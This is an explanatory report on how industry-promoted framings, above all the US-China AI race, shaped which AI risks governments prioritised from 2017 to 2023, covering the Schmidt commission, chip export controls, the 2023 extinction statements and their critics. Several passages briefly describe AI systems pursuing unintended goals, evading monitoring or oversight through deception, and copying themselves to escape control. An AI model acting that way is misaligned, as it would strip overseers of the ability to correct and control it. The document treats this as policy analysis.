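# How commercially motivated framings have shaped which AI risks governments prioritize

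## What a commercial framing is and how it could displace a risk

A commercial framing of artificial intelligence (AI) policy is a way of describing the subject that firms or investors promote and would profit from if governments adopted it, whether or not its promoters believe it. Companies that sell AI models, chips or computing have promoted several: that the United States and China are in a race that one side will win, that every country should own or control the AI it depends on, that governments should back a domestic firm against foreign rivals, and that freely downloadable models make a country more secure. People disagree about whether these ideas have drawn governments' attention away from the danger that AI systems could escape human control, and about whether talk of that danger is itself a sales pitch.

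On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The draft contained "a voluntary framework" for companies to share new models with the government before release (Semafor, 2026, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*). Within two weeks, Trump issued an order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

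### Framing, agendas and capture

Communication researchers often use the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

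The race narrative fits the same scheme. The problem is that the United States might fall behind, and the cause is Chinese progress together with domestic rules that slow American firms. The moral judgment is that an authoritarian state must not lead, and the remedy is to build faster. A hostile state's use of AI for cyberattacks fits easily into this account. The possibility that an AI system might escape control has no place in it, even though the account is consistent with that possibility.

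A framing can change people's decisions even when every statement in it is true. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described one program as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same program as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Omission can also shape national debates. Before the 1991 Gulf War, by Entman's account, American elites argued vigorously over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, but almost none of them pressed for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A vigorous debate over how best to win an AI race could leave out other options in the same way.

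Agenda setting is influence over which problems a government attends to, rather than which remedy it picks. A company influences the agenda if it persuades a ministry that the real problem is slow construction of data centers, whereas persuading the ministry to choose voluntary testing over licensing affects the remedy. Officials can give serious attention to only a few problems at once, and *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, describes the choice among them as triage. Crowding out happens when one concern's rise causes another to lose attention, money or legal force it would otherwise have had.

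Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than crowding out. The economist George Stigler set out the classic model in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In this model, established firms want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Stigler's argument as a reason to write few new technology laws, since the largest firms would shape them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a broader definition that requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced it. Under this definition, weak rules, or no rules, can also count as capture. Crowding out can occur without capture, since a company's slogan could push loss of control off the agenda even if the policy that followed served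 the public on balance.

### Why loss of control is easy to displace

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as in cyberattacks or weapons development. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, even if nobody means any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit the training data but was not the one they intended.

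In the same review, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A system would need capabilities such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It would also need a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave it the access to do so. The more common worry is that this propensity would come from misalignment, but a person could also instruct a system to undermine control, so misuse and loss of control overlap.

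Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control, though more capable systems have appeared since.

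This uncertainty already puts the risk at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while officials who wait for proof may leave society exposed. A data center, by contrast, has a price, a site and an opening date that often falls within one term of office. A minister could therefore prioritize it over a risk of disputed probability without being under anyone's influence.

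Chipmakers and cloud vendors earn revenue from every national build-out, and the firms that buy chips gain when governments subsidize capacity. Nobody earns comparable sums from keeping AI systems under control. Dickinson uses the economist Mancur Olson's work to explain why this matters in politics. Voters have little reason to fight for a benefit spread thinly across the public, while an industry with a large stake has strong reason to fight for its interests. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms also have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and countries face a similar trade-off when they believe that others are not taking comparable precautions. The race narrative therefore describes a real pressure, and belief in the narrative can add to that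 pressure.

Safety researchers, testing organizations and the nonprofits that fund them depend on interest in loss-of-control risk, and a large AI company might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. These interests are small or mixed compared with those behind a build-out. Banks, by contrast, stand to lose money from cyberattacks now. Binkley and O'Brien recount that in April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Similar worries led to the order that Trump postponed. Misuse with an identifiable victim can evidently reach the top of the agenda even in a government that constantly talks about winning.

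Concern about loss of control may also displace other risks. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts: a statement on extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto for faster technology by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms to marginalized communities. They argue that all three outlooks narrow the range of policies people consider, and that predictions of catastrophe turn governance toward speculative risks and away from present ones. By Entman's definition, concern about loss of control is therefore a framing too. Comparing one text from each camp can show how the camps argue, but not which arguments influenced a government.

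### How a company's phrase becomes policy

Wei and colleagues offer the most systematic account of how companies influence law. They sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms, drawn largely from research on other industries. In January and February 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and other policy experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee reviewed a table of mechanisms and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI policy.

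Agenda setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, though the study uses the term broadly, to include promoting favorable standards and measurements as well as influencing the choice of problems. Interviewees reported that companies regularly presented safety as being in conflict with innovation, defended open-source models as a source of growth, and told policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. Companies also held workshops for officials on which harms deserved attention. A company might prefer to leave out subjects besides loss of control. One AI ethics researcher complained that developers kept the conversation on generated text and images, and so away from police, military and surveillance uses.

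Advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers through lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Trade associations can make one firm's position look like an industry consensus, and in one interviewee's experience, governments often defer to that consensus. Wei and colleagues add that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. One observer's reading, in the forum post *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), is that all the leading American developers opposed strong regulation to some degree, that some accepted weaker safety rules, and that all except Anthropic supported preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, even without an adequate federal framework to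 replace them.

Companies also pay for research, which came up in ten interviews. University labs need money, as well as computing power on a scale that few besides the large firms have. These needs can influence which questions they study. Funding can work without changing anyone's mind. As a former congressional staffer observed, a company can support people whose sincere convictions already match its interests. A phrase from a sales presentation may then reach a legislator as an independent expert's finding.

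Control of information came up in nine interviews. Companies withhold some facts, such as the contents of training data, and publicize others, such as responsible uses that make new rules look unnecessary. This matters a lot for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies hold much of the evidence. Developers know what safety problems arose in development and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Officials who hear little about misalignment may conclude that there is little evidence of it.

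Staff also move from government to industry. Wei and colleagues describe AI companies hiring lobbying firms that employ former congressional staff, and one interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, and several expected them to matter more once there were regulations to interpret.

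The numbers count the interviews that raised each mechanism, not how often the mechanism worked. The sample was small and not random, and the study left out cases in which industry influence benefited the public. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. That is some evidence against the popular theory that big AI firms talk about danger to shut out small ones, though it dates from before most AI rules existed.

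### Four tests

Evidence that a company promoted an idea and that a government later neglected a risk does not show that the first caused the second. Four questions help to separate the steps in the argument.

1. Origin: who coined the idea, and who spread it?
2. Adoption: does the idea appear in official text, such as a law, an executive order, a national strategy or a budget?
3. Displacement: did attention, money or legal duties directed at loss of control fall?
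4. Cause: would they have fallen anyway?

Official documents can usually show whether a government adopted a commercial framing, but not whether the framing changed its priorities. Entman warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on its audience, and a minister may borrow a fashionable phrase to justify a decision made on other grounds. Showing that a framing displaced a risk also requires a baseline of earlier attention to that risk. A government that never spent anything on loss of control has no budget to cut, and if a commercial framing kept the subject from ever arising, the record will show no decline. Speeches, funding and legal duties can also move in different directions, so it matters which of them changed.

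Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the framing. Elections are an obvious rival explanation. Trump had pledged to undo the AI safety rules of his predecessor, Joe Biden, and an administration with that commitment might have dropped them without any influence from chip vendors. Officials may also have judged for themselves that the evidence for loss of control was weak, or that Chinese competition was serious. Timing can help decide between these explanations. If attention to a risk fell before the framing arrived, the framing did not start the decline. It can also help to compare governments that heard the same pitch and responded differently, or drafts of a law from before and after companies intervened.

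### Motive and truth

A commercial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Whether Chinese developers are close behind American ones, for example, depends on their models and chips, not on whether an American company profits from saying so. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim and look for what the speaker has left out, but not to dismiss it. One interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues described former officials who testified to Congress for a cryptocurrency exchange and mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer.

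The same rule applies to people who warn about catastrophe. When leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown in 2026, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Evidence about AI systems could show whether the concerns are overblown, but whether the speakers are self-serving doesn't change the size of the risk. Accusations of capture deserve the same scrutiny, since Wei and colleagues found that companies sometimes make them when it appears to serve their own interests.

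Several of the ideas are also older than the companies that now promote them. The idea of national champions comes from twentieth-century industrial policy, in which governments favored domestic manufacturers. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed traced today's arguments against AI regulation to the techno-libertarian rhetoric of the 1990s. A vendor can still make an old idea more influential by paying to spread it or by attaching it to a product, so tracing an idea's origin has to include who spread it as well as who coined it. But officials who already believed in industrial policy may have needed little persuading.

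## 2017 to 2022: how the race with China entered US policy

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It mentions both the plan and Putin's remark in a passage on growing talk of an AI "arms race".

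*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reports that American technology and defense circles took notice immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the new contest to the space race and judged it at least as consequential.

Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, said in a May 2026 episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Americans treated the plan as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. In Siegel's view, they misread much of it. English readers took one line to mean that China would become *the* primary AI power, but Chinese has no articles, so the line could also mean *a* primary one. Siegel does not claim to settle the translation. A term that some translated as AGI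 appeared in a passage on basic research and more likely referred to general-purpose models. The plan was also closer to a wish list than to a program, since regional governments carry out such plans and compete for central government funding.

These mistakes could have spread without a company promoting them. Siegel points to a trade war that was already starting and a shortage of Americans who knew China well or could judge claims about AI independently. But that shortage created an opportunity for anyone who offered to tell officials what China was doing.

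### Early uses by companies

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory, was using the race with China to seek public money as early as 2017. According to *New Yorker* reporting that Transformer recounts, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer does not report that OpenAI received any money as a result, so the episode does not show that the argument worked.

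Mark Zuckerberg made a more public version of the argument in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. His argument gave senators a reason to hesitate over privacy rules, the immediate threat to Facebook's business, but did not concern keeping AI systems under control.

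### Eric Schmidt and the Commission

Eric Schmidt did far more than Altman or Zuckerberg to bring the idea into government. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and from 2016 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. He had once favored doing business in China, and argued for staying even after hackers attacked Google in 2009. In November 2017, when he chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet, he told a national security summit that America's lead in AI would last about five years before China caught up "extremely quickly" (techyes, *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'*, 2017). *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a long magazine profile, places his change of mind between 2018 and 2021, but the speech suggests that it came earlier, before he ran a government commission.

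Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act for 2019, with Schmidt as its chair. According to Siegel, Schmidt had essentially suggested the commission himself. Defense Secretary James Mattis had also advocated it in a letter. Congress asked the commissioners how AI could serve national security and defense needs, and did not mention China by name.

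The 15 commissioners included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and later all of Amazon; Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; and Gilman Louie, who had run the CIA's venture capital arm. Amazon and Oracle sell computing to the government. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) lists both, along with Google and Microsoft, among the companies that received multibillion-dollar contracts from the Pentagon as it turned toward "data driven" warfare.

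Schmidt's interests were also substantial. He remained a technical adviser to Alphabet while he chaired the Commission. When he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive at the Commission's 2019 conference, he joked that he worked "with, and for, both of them". Northrop reports that in June 2022 he still owned about $5.3 billion in Alphabet stock, and he sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, an AI contractor that had won an Air Force contract the year before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, had to sue to get the Commission's records.

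Northrop found no evidence that Google or Schmidt's other companies received special treatment. Schmidt's spokesperson at a later nonprofit said that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and recused themselves when they saw a conflict of interest. Gary Rieschel, a venture investor who worked with Schmidt on China policy, called him "100 percent sincere". Schmidt may well have been sincere, but he also used the race with China to argue against regulating his old industry. He told Axios in 2022 that antitrust was a domestic matter and that "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win".

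The Commission's final report, published in 2021, was about 750 pages long and mentioned China more than 600 times. The commissioners wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" and warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader within a decade if trends did not change. Paul Lekas, a former Commission staff member, told Northrop that its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense". Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who follows Chinese AI, disputed the forecast. He saw an enduring American lead and "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities".

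The commissioners recommended spending $8 billion a year on defense research on AI and $32 billion a year on research outside defense. They also wanted closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, easier immigration for scientists and engineers, and tighter export controls on the equipment used to make semiconductors. Much of this would bring business to companies like those that employed some of the commissioners, but a government worried about Chinese military power might have wanted the same things.

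The report's position on safety is harder to sum up. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion article critical of the industry, quotes a passage in which the commissioners warned of the danger of moving too slowly. They wrote that putting off adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", who might have to fight a modern adversary with old tools. The commissioners also argued that the United States should not ban autonomous weapons. Yll Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, told Northrop that critics overlooked how much the report contained on values, including two chapters, out of 16, on responsible and ethical use.

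Responsible use and loss of control are different subjects, though they overlap. An army could follow excellent rules on use and still have a misaligned system.

### From the report to the chip controls

Much of the Commission's work quickly became law. By June 2022, according to Northrop, presidents had signed 54 pieces of legislation that the Commission had written, and its report had heavily influenced a China competition bill that Congress was still negotiating. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, contrasted the report with the many government reports that nobody reads, and attributed the difference partly to who wrote it. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request also grew, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 by Transformer's figures, but this was far short of what the commissioners had wanted.

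The count of 54 indicates how effectively the Commission influenced legislation, but not how many of those measures depended on the argument about China. Congress might have funded AI research or military software without that argument.

People also moved from Schmidt's projects into government. In 2020, he assembled a China Strategy Group to draft a technology strategy for the next administration, and two members, Elizabeth Economy and Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden administration. Politico reported in 2022 that more than a dozen employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had past ties to Schmidt, and that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, was indirectly paying the salaries of two. Schmidt Futures denied any impropriety and said 20 organizations had pooled money to help a chronically underfunded office. When the Commission closed, Schmidt continued its work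 through a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired about a dozen of the Commission's staff.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier AI policy had mostly concerned research, talent and military adoption. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the controls as a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power that frontier AI depends on.

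The controls fit the Commission's recommendation on chipmaking equipment, but the Commission was only one of their sources. According to Transformer's summary of its reporting, *Wired* traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. One was Matheny, who had also worked at the Commission and, before that, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. The controls were therefore linked both to Schmidt's circle and to people worried about catastrophe.

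### Two accounts of who made the narrative

Siegel tries to explain why a few people had so much influence. In the 2026 talk *Hybrid Experts and the AI “Arms Race”*, Siegel calls them hybrid experts, people who combine public and private roles and whom governments trust to interpret a technology that few officials understand. The main example is Schmidt, who was already advising the Pentagon when he began to warn about China. Many officials knew him, and his years at Google gave his warnings technical authority.

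On this account, Schmidt's influence was personal, unlike ordinary lobbying. Officials know that a lobbyist speaks for a client and can discount the message. Schmidt no longer ran Google, so they could treat him as an expert or a public servant, even though he had kept his shares and investments. Siegel also thinks this pattern is likely to recur because AI knowledge is concentrated in a few companies. If practical experience counts as expertise, and only a few laboratories can provide it, governments will keep hearing from people with ties to those laboratories.

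Siegel compares several narratives about AI over 10 to 12 years to see which gain momentum in government and who promotes them. The evidence includes the public record of Schmidt's speeches and appointments and minutes of the Defense Innovation Board. A second case gives the theory some support. The idea that AI could threaten human survival also gained momentum when a famous businessman took it up, as Elon Musk did in a 2017 speech to the National Governors Association. This suggests that hybrid experts can promote a warning about AI as effectively as the idea of a race.

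A history like this can show who was in contact and the order of events, but it can't easily show how much influence anyone had. Schmidt spoke, Mattis wrote a letter and Congress acted, but Mattis and Congress may have wanted a commission anyway. Siegel concedes much of this, citing the worsening relationship with China and a "messy picture" in which many people made claims about AI. Siegel does not argue that the narrative would never have existed without one or two of them. The more modest claim that Schmidt made an existing idea far more prominent is much easier to defend.

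*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a preprint by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim on how technology companies have used the race narrative, puts more weight on industry as a whole. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the paper and adds interviews with specialists on China. The paper traces how the narrative was used to support a broad policy agenda that included military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. It also takes a historical approach, comparing what executives and investors told the public and Congress with what their companies wanted at the time. Zuckerberg's testimony fits the pattern, as do the defense companies Palantir and Scale AI, which called for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China while winning Pentagon contracts. Scale AI received a $249 million defense deal in 2022.

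The article covers more companies than Siegel's account and shows motive better. But a match between a firm's argument and its interest doesn't show that the argument changed an official's mind. Stronger evidence would be that similar companies did worse when they asked for similar favors without mentioning China, and the article offers no such comparison. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who described "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Sacks knows Washington, so this testimony is useful, but people can also attach the word to proposals that would have passed without it.

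Transformer, which published the article, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, another think tank that the article says influenced the Biden administration. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. The article's author is also a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, which the foundation supports, and Hashim, a co-author of the paper, edits Transformer. The article discloses most of this. It also lists the foundation among those who shaped the policy it criticizes, so the funding has not obviously softened the account, but the outlet's ties to groups it covers are still a reason for caution.

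Some of the works that call the race a construction also quote the same researcher, so they do not count as separate findings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" built and promoted the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the race began as a fiction and that many of its promoters stand to benefit directly. The repeated citations do show that the argument has spread. The alleged fiction is that China is pursuing global dominance through AI. Even if it is not, a narrower rivalry over chips and military uses could be real.

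### Reasons other than profit

Commercial interests alone do not easily explain the chip controls. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, lost sales because it could no longer sell its best products to Chinese customers. It later called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stricter controls. If these companies had controlled the race narrative, it probably would not have led to export controls.

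AI developers had more to gain, since they benefit when their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for tighter controls. Commercial interest may therefore have contributed to the policy, but only part of the industry stood to benefit.

Security officials had their own reasons for describing AI as a race with China. After reviewing 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" published by 2024 and selected policy documents, He and Heeks concluded that the narrative came largely from officials and policy commentators who saw AI as a matter of national security, because the same systems can serve civilian and military purposes. Washington had also begun to turn against China before the AI race, at least as early as the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" in 2011. The National Security Strategy of 2017 called China a "strategic competitor"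 before Schmidt's Commission existed. The Chinese military, meanwhile, was moving toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

He and Heeks also report the commercial explanation, which they treat as a line of criticism. Several scholars in their review argue that talk of a cold war serves technology firms and defense contractors by making regulation or ethical scrutiny look like a luxury. The review's design probably favors the security explanation, because He and Heeks searched for "AI cold war", a security term, and prioritized policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. A search for company testimony about an "AI race" might have found more evidence of commercial motives. The Commission shows how hard the two explanations are to separate, since classifying its report as a government document means treating Schmidt, Jassy and Catz as part of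 the government.

According to a British International Studies Association (BISA) summary of a study comparing official AI narratives, the US government presents itself as a challenged leader and China as a threat to the US economy, US security and a "free and open" international order. This only partly supports the security explanation, because it shows what the government came to believe, or at least to say, but not where it got the idea.

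Philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk also supported containment. Slowing China could look like a safety measure to them, because if AGI would give its first owner a permanent advantage, an authoritarian state getting it first would itself be a catastrophe. Transformer reports that this argument became popular in the Biden administration mainly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* places the argument earlier, in the 2021 and 2022 discussions that led to the controls. If Transformer has the timing right, the race to AGI was more a reason to keep and extend the original controls than a cause of them.

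### What the race argument displaced before 2023

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. They warned that a real race could lead competitors to cut corners on safety and governance, while talk of one could already do harm by making careful discussion harder and pushing countries toward conflict. This was an early form of the argument that the race narrative crowds out safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on industry's role, so that paper develops the earlier warning and is not an independent check on it.

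One danger of the framing is that it could start the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cautions that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, British experts made a similar point in a collection of Cambridge essays and also warned that talk of an arms race narrows political choices.

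Siegel thinks the race crowded out some other concerns in this period, mainly AI ethics. Grassroots campaigns had raised ethical objections to AI, and in Siegel's account the government and industry turned these objections into voluntary "responsible AI" initiatives while most of the momentum went to the race. Bajraktari offered the Commission's two chapters on responsible use as proof that values were central, but Siegel would probably see them as lip service that left the main direction of policy unchanged.

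The Cairo Review article describes a change more closely related to catastrophic risk. It says that in 2021 and 2022, a general concern with preventing the misuse of advanced AI became a concern that China in particular might misuse AI or reach AGI first. If so, the concern narrowed, since a criminal group or a careless American company can also cause harm with AI. But the narrower concern still included misuse.

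There is much less evidence that the race narrative reduced attention to loss of control before 2023. The subject had researchers and a few wealthy supporters, but governments were not yet giving it much attention that a rival concern could take away. The race narrative may still have kept it off the agenda. Yet people who had studied existential risk were entering government in these years, and at least one of them helped write the chip controls.

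Schmidt himself treated competition and restraint as compatible. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Schmidt (2022) described the stakes of commercial competition with China as immense. He also proposed that rivals explore limits on AI capabilities while competing, and that the United States and China continue to collaborate where their interests overlapped.

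## 2023: loss of control reaches governments, and critics call it a sales pitch

In a 2016 report on the future of AI, the Obama White House concluded that the fear of superintelligent machines escaping human control should have little effect on current policy. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that listed problems controlling AI as a source of substantial risk. The heads of the leading AI companies had helped bring about this change, and critics suspected them of advertising their products.

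### From open letters to official texts

The year's first big push came from outside those companies. On March 22, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" they asked. They also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and wanted watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

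On May 16, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. He also suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. But loss of control was not the hearing's main focus. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman had meant the effect on jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs.

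The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed two weeks later. Its single sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The New York Times reported more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. CIO Dive found none from Amazon or from its partner Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed the three lab heads first among the notable names.

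The pause would have delayed the laboratories' work by six months, and their heads did not endorse it. The extinction statement did not propose a policy or mention control or misalignment, so a company could sign it and then support almost any rules, or no rules at all.

Companies also popularized the term "frontier AI." In July 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for "frontier AI" models, meaning those capable enough to endanger public safety. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In September, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The term directs attention to the next and most capable models, which only a few companies can build, and away from the weaker systems that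 employers, lenders and police forces were already using.

Three official texts followed within three days. On October 30, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that grew out of their Hiroshima summit. They asked developers to look for risks that included models "self-replicating" or training other models. The same day, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report their safety tests on the most powerful models. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". On November 1, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the 28 countries and the European Union warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

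In all three texts, misuse came before loss of control. Only Biden's order created a legal duty, mainly to report. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes that November, though the American one was renamed without the word "safety" in June 2025, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Anyone claiming that a later framing pushed loss of control aside has to start from these real but modest commitments.

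### The critics' argument

Critics objected almost at once. In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* argued that the specter of all-powerful AI encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, excerpted the editorial. The institute's director, Amba Kak, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

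Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the ways in which talk of extinction could benefit a company. Put together, the critics' points make an argument like this:

1. To describe AI as powerful enough to end humanity is to advertise it, which helps its makers to attract investors and staff.
2. Officials who believe the warning turn to those makers for advice and write costly rules, which large companies can afford and small ones cannot.
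3. Officials have limited time, so attention to extinction comes at the expense of bias, surveillance, copyright and disinformation.
4. Therefore, talk of extinction benefits the leading AI companies at the expense of their smaller rivals and of people whom AI already harms.

Few critics make the whole argument. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, mainly argues that the focus on extinction is a distraction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but consider extinction a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and nobody will be left to care about them if it does not. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by their AlgorithmWatch colleague Kayser-Bril (2026), goes further and describes a deliberate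 tactic. It contrasts AI executives, who point to future harms, with tobacco executives, who asked for more research into present ones. Kayser-Bril's best example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech and seconds later praised voluntary American rules. Kayser-Bril also writes that US government documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the 2016 White House report discussed machines escaping control and even human extinction.

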